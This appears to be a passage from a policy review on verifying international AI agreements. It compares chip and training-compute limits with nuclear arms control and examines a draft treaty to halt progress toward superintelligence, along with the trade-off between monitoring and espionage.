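*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many stress how AI differs from nuclear technology, and four differences matter most for the choice of instrument.

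Nuclear inspectors can take samples from a site and find traces of material that a government never declared, but chips leave no comparable trace in a building after they are removed. Inspectors looking for a secret data centre would have to rely on signs such as electricity use, heat and purchase records, which many legitimate businesses also produce.

Model weights have no nuclear counterpart. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium to build the bomb, but a model's weights are already the finished product. Anyone who downloads them needs only enough chips to run the model, far fewer than it took to train.

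A fixed threshold for AI training also covers fewer of the systems it was meant to cover each time someone finds a more efficient method. The IAEA can keep its threshold for plutonium because the amount needed for a bomb stays much the same from one decade to the next.

AI is used throughout the economy, and private companies develop most of it. An agency that inspected every important use of AI would have to enter banks, hospitals and military bases, whereas nuclear inspectors mostly visit a limited number of specialised sites.

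Better inspection could reduce the first and last of these difficulties, for example by concentrating on the largest data centres, but it would do little about the other two. Even a perfect count of the world's chips would not bring back published weights or prevent better algorithms from reducing the number of chips needed.

Hatz nevertheless argues that the comparison can be useful without supplying a template. One example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, and some scholars think it did so because the plan seemed designed to preserve the American lead. China could see a chip agreement run by the United States and its allies in much the same way, even if the agreement suited the hardware well.

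### When better monitoring means better spying

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into their dead zone, but a treaty can avoid part of this problem by limiting how many AI chips a country may own. Inspectors would have to find and count the chips but wouldn't need to know what the chips are calculating. Baker and colleagues confirm that verifying such a limit requires only the search for undeclared chips, the fourth item on their list. The rule would resemble the limits on battleships between the world wars.

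A rule about use is much harder to check than a limit on ownership. The same computing cluster may train a commercial chatbot, analyse intelligence and support military research, so an inspector looking for a forbidden training run could learn about all three. But a limit on ownership restricts all uses, including medical research and weather forecasting, so governments may refuse it even though inspectors could verify it.

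*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a more modest rule, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. The rule would give each side warning of what the other was doing without limiting anyone's abilities. To check the declarations, inspectors might still need to know how many chips a country has, how it connects them and how heavily it uses them. The same information would reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis and where the bottlenecks are.

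Daley argues that better technology can make the problem worse, even if it also lets inspectors learn more from less access. An AI system that finds signs of a secret training run in power records may also infer from them how often a laboratory runs experiments. The other side can store the records and analyse them again with better systems in ten years. A cautious government will therefore release less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the other country can then use this doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which make the first government more cautious.

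The nuclear test ban talks show that the acceptable amount of doubt about compliance can be a political matter. Verifying a complete ban required on-site inspections because seismographs could not always distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from a calculation. The two governments settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, the only kind that required such inspections.

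Daley's circle is plausible and supported by historical examples, but nobody has observed it in AI. The 1987 missile treaty shows that it is not inevitable, because negotiators can sometimes find a measurement that reveals little else. Daley wants AI monitoring to have a similar property, *filterability*, which would let the inspected country check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The sealed cluster that Baker and colleagues propose is one attempt at this. Nobody knows whether it would work against a hostile government, and it could not stop that government from combining the results with what its spies and satellites find.

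### A treaty written for AI

Since each existing instrument leaves large gaps, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty from scratch for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation. The draft, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, and believe that building it with anything like current methods could lead to human extinction.

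The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the California and New York laws. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

The figure of 16 chips follows from the two compute thresholds. At half their top speed in a low-precision format, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The owner of an unmonitored group could therefore reach the lower threshold easily but would find the upper one impractical.

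Better algorithms would undermine this arrangement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 unmonitored chips could then train it in a week. If the computing needed fell to a sixth each year, as in a more recent estimate, the same drop would take about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues therefore conclude that limits on chips can't last without limits on research.

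The table shows the main instruments the draft adds to the inspection of chips.

| Added instrument | Gap it is meant to close | What it costs in intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved training methods | New algorithms in permitted training runs | Inspectors see training code and data |
| Ban on some research into algorithms and chips | Falling need for computing | Limits on publishing, teaching and funding |
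| Interviews and employment checks | Secret research | Foreign officials question scientists, and governments track where they work |
| Resident auditors | Forbidden research inside other projects | Outsiders work inside selected organisations |
| Protection and asylum for whistleblowers | Hidden chips and research | Employers can't use secrecy agreements to stop such reports |
| Possible limits on chip production | Stockpiling before a country leaves the treaty | Fewer chips for harmless uses |

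The list of approved methods works better for new inventions than the chemical weapons schedules do, because nobody may use a new method in monitored training until the treaty's technical body approves it. The draft also removes the need to prove intent, since a developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation is presumed to have been aiming for superintelligence.

The research ban is the only one of these instruments that acts directly on the discovery of new algorithms, and it is the hardest to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic training in the field. A large secret project would probably attract notice, but Scher and colleagues concede that a new approach to machine intelligence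 might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

A ban could still slow research even if some scientists evaded it. Most scientists want to keep their jobs and obey the law, and a discovery spreads more slowly if nobody may publish it. Scher and colleagues also mention a gentler precedent, an international centre that from 1994 helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work so they had less reason to sell their skills.

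The draft's procedure for inspecting suspected sites has an obvious flaw, because the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory. The host country would have to grant access within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's executive council had agreed unanimously, and these two countries are the council's first members. The draft compensates by sharing all monitoring data with both governments and letting them rely on their own intelligence services.

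Taiwan is a different problem, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. Nuclear history does offer a practical solution here. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

The draft does much less about models that already exist. Because nobody can recall published weights, it limits only how much further people may train them. People could keep using existing models, partly because, as Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025, these did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much on their own. That assumption is weaker now that AI does a growing share of the leading companies' research. If existing models can help invent better algorithms, inspectors would have to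 monitor what people use them for, which the paper describes as more invasive and perhaps impossible.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful technology, impose losses on industry, risk leaks of secret information and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also accept that the political will for it does not yet exist. In their view, even a 10 per cent chance of extinction justifies these drawbacks. Readers who put the danger much lower will probably find foreign interviews of scientists and limits on teaching hard to defend. The draft shows how much a regime may need to add once it tries to cover more than the hardware.

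### How much time a chip regime could buy

Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to prevent violations of a fixed limit indefinitely, because chips improve, algorithms become more efficient and the world makes more chips every year. They see a more modest role for verification than enforcing a permanent halt. It would monitor frontier AI so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before these abilities spread.

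A regime for revealing large training runs has to work quickly. Daley points out that if inspectors discover a forbidden run after the developer has finished and copied the model, they are too late to prevent anything. If a run takes 90 days, inspectors who review chip records every 30 days have at least two chances to notice it before it ends, while annual inspections will probably miss it altogether. Advance declarations would give inspectors even more time, at least when developers are honest.

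Disclosure alone would not slow AI development. Baker and colleagues mention limits on making and acquiring chips, and perhaps on research experiments that need a lot of computing. These limits would be expensive, but they would apply to something inspectors can find. They would also somewhat slow the discovery of new algorithms, which often takes a lot of computing, without banning research itself.

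The time new hardware would take is a reason not to wait for it. Ansari cites an estimate that counters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or at least five and a half years in total. If the computing needed for a given ability fell to a third of its level each year, it would be about 420 times lower by then. If it fell to a sixth each year, it would be about 19,000 times lower. Nobody knows whether either trend will last that long, but a threshold chosen today would very likely be useless by the time the counters could enforce it. Ansari also expects chipmaking to become less concentrated, which would weaken control over the supply.

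Inspections, cameras and registers could start much sooner, so they suit a temporary regime better. The thresholds would have to be easy to change. The ozone treaty has a quick procedure for amending its phase-outs, and the draft superintelligence treaty goes further. In an emergency, the head of the draft treaty's technical body could lower a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it.

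A regime of this kind fits chips reasonably well and the other channels poorly. It could reveal or delay a very large training run as long as such runs still need thousands of chips in places that inspectors can find. It could not control a model whose weights are already public, and could do little about one that developers can train with modest equipment. Any delay would be valuable only if governments used the time, for example to repair software flaws or improve defences against biological attacks.

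Tests could partly answer how long the regime would remain useful. An international group of scientists spent two decades trying out methods for detecting nuclear explosions, and the 1996 test-ban treaty adopted many of them. Daley recommends much shorter rounds of testing for AI, in which companies and governments find out what a monitoring system detects, what information it exposes and how quickly it raises the alarm. These tests could start in a volunteer's data centre before anyone had agreed to a limit.
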